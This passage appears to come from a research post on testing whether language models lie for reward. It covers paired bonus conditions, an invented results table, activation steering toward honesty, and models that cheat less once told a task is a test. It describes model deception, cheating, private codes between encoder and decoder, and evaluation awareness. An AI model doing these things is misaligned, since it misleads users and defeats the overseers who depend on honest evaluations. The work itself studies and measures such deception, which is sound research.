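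To hold competence fixed, the tester should use the same tables and equally difficult instructions in both conditions. A third condition can mention the bonus but give it to an unrelated company, in case mentioning high sales alone makes the model write larger numbers. The tester should also ask neutral questions about the figures several times, as Ren and colleagues did, and leave out any table that the model can't read reliably.

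The decoder should be independent and shouldn't know which condition a message came from. If the same model encoded and decoded the messages and knew about the bonus both times, it could use a private code to hide the inflated figures.

Because each table appears in both conditions, the tester can compare the results in pairs. Here are invented results for 200 tables:

| | Correct with the bonus | Wrong with the bonus |
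|---|---|---|
| Correct without the bonus | 150 | 30 |
| Wrong without the bonus | 6 | 14 |

The 14 tables that came back wrong both times are probably just difficult, so the evidence comes from the 36 whose result changed. If the bonus made no difference, about half of those 36 should have gone wrong only with the bonus and half only without it. A split at least as lopsided as 30 to 6 would then occur by chance less than once in 10,000 experiments.

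If most of the 30 wrong tables show sales that are too high, and reversing the bonus reverses the errors, carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The neutral questions would have shown that the model could read the correct figures. Giving wrong figures under these conditions comes close to Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie, although whether the model intended anybody to believe them is still partly a matter of interpretation. It helps to offer a reward instead of giving an order, because a model that inflates figures on request may only be following instructions.

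MASK already makes this kind of comparison, but its two conditions involve different tasks. Writing a press statement is harder than answering a short question, so some of the "lies" in its results could be writing mistakes, particularly for weak models.

Another approach is to keep the task fixed and change the model's activations. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) added signals associated with honesty to the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, which raised the model's MASK score from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. The model's weights stayed the same, so a lack of knowledge can't explain most of the original lies, unless the steering also made the model more evasive or its neutral answers less stable.

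The greatest difficulty with current models may be that they notice when they are being tested. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task that it could cheat on, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line made little difference for Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). These results are tentative and come from one task, and the line changed whether the model thought it was being observed, not whether it had something to gain.

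Models can also suspect a test without being told. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audit conversations with Claude Mythos 5.2, evidence from inside the network linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. The figure was 35% for Mythos 5.1.

If such a model writes accurate tables with and without the bonus, it may be honest, or it may have recognized the offer as a test. The tester can repeat both conditions with an added line announcing a test. If the bonus distorts the figures only when that line is absent, the model can evidently avoid distorting them when told it is being tested. If the figures are accurate in all four cases, the result is reassuring only to the extent that the model took the offer to be real when no test was announced.
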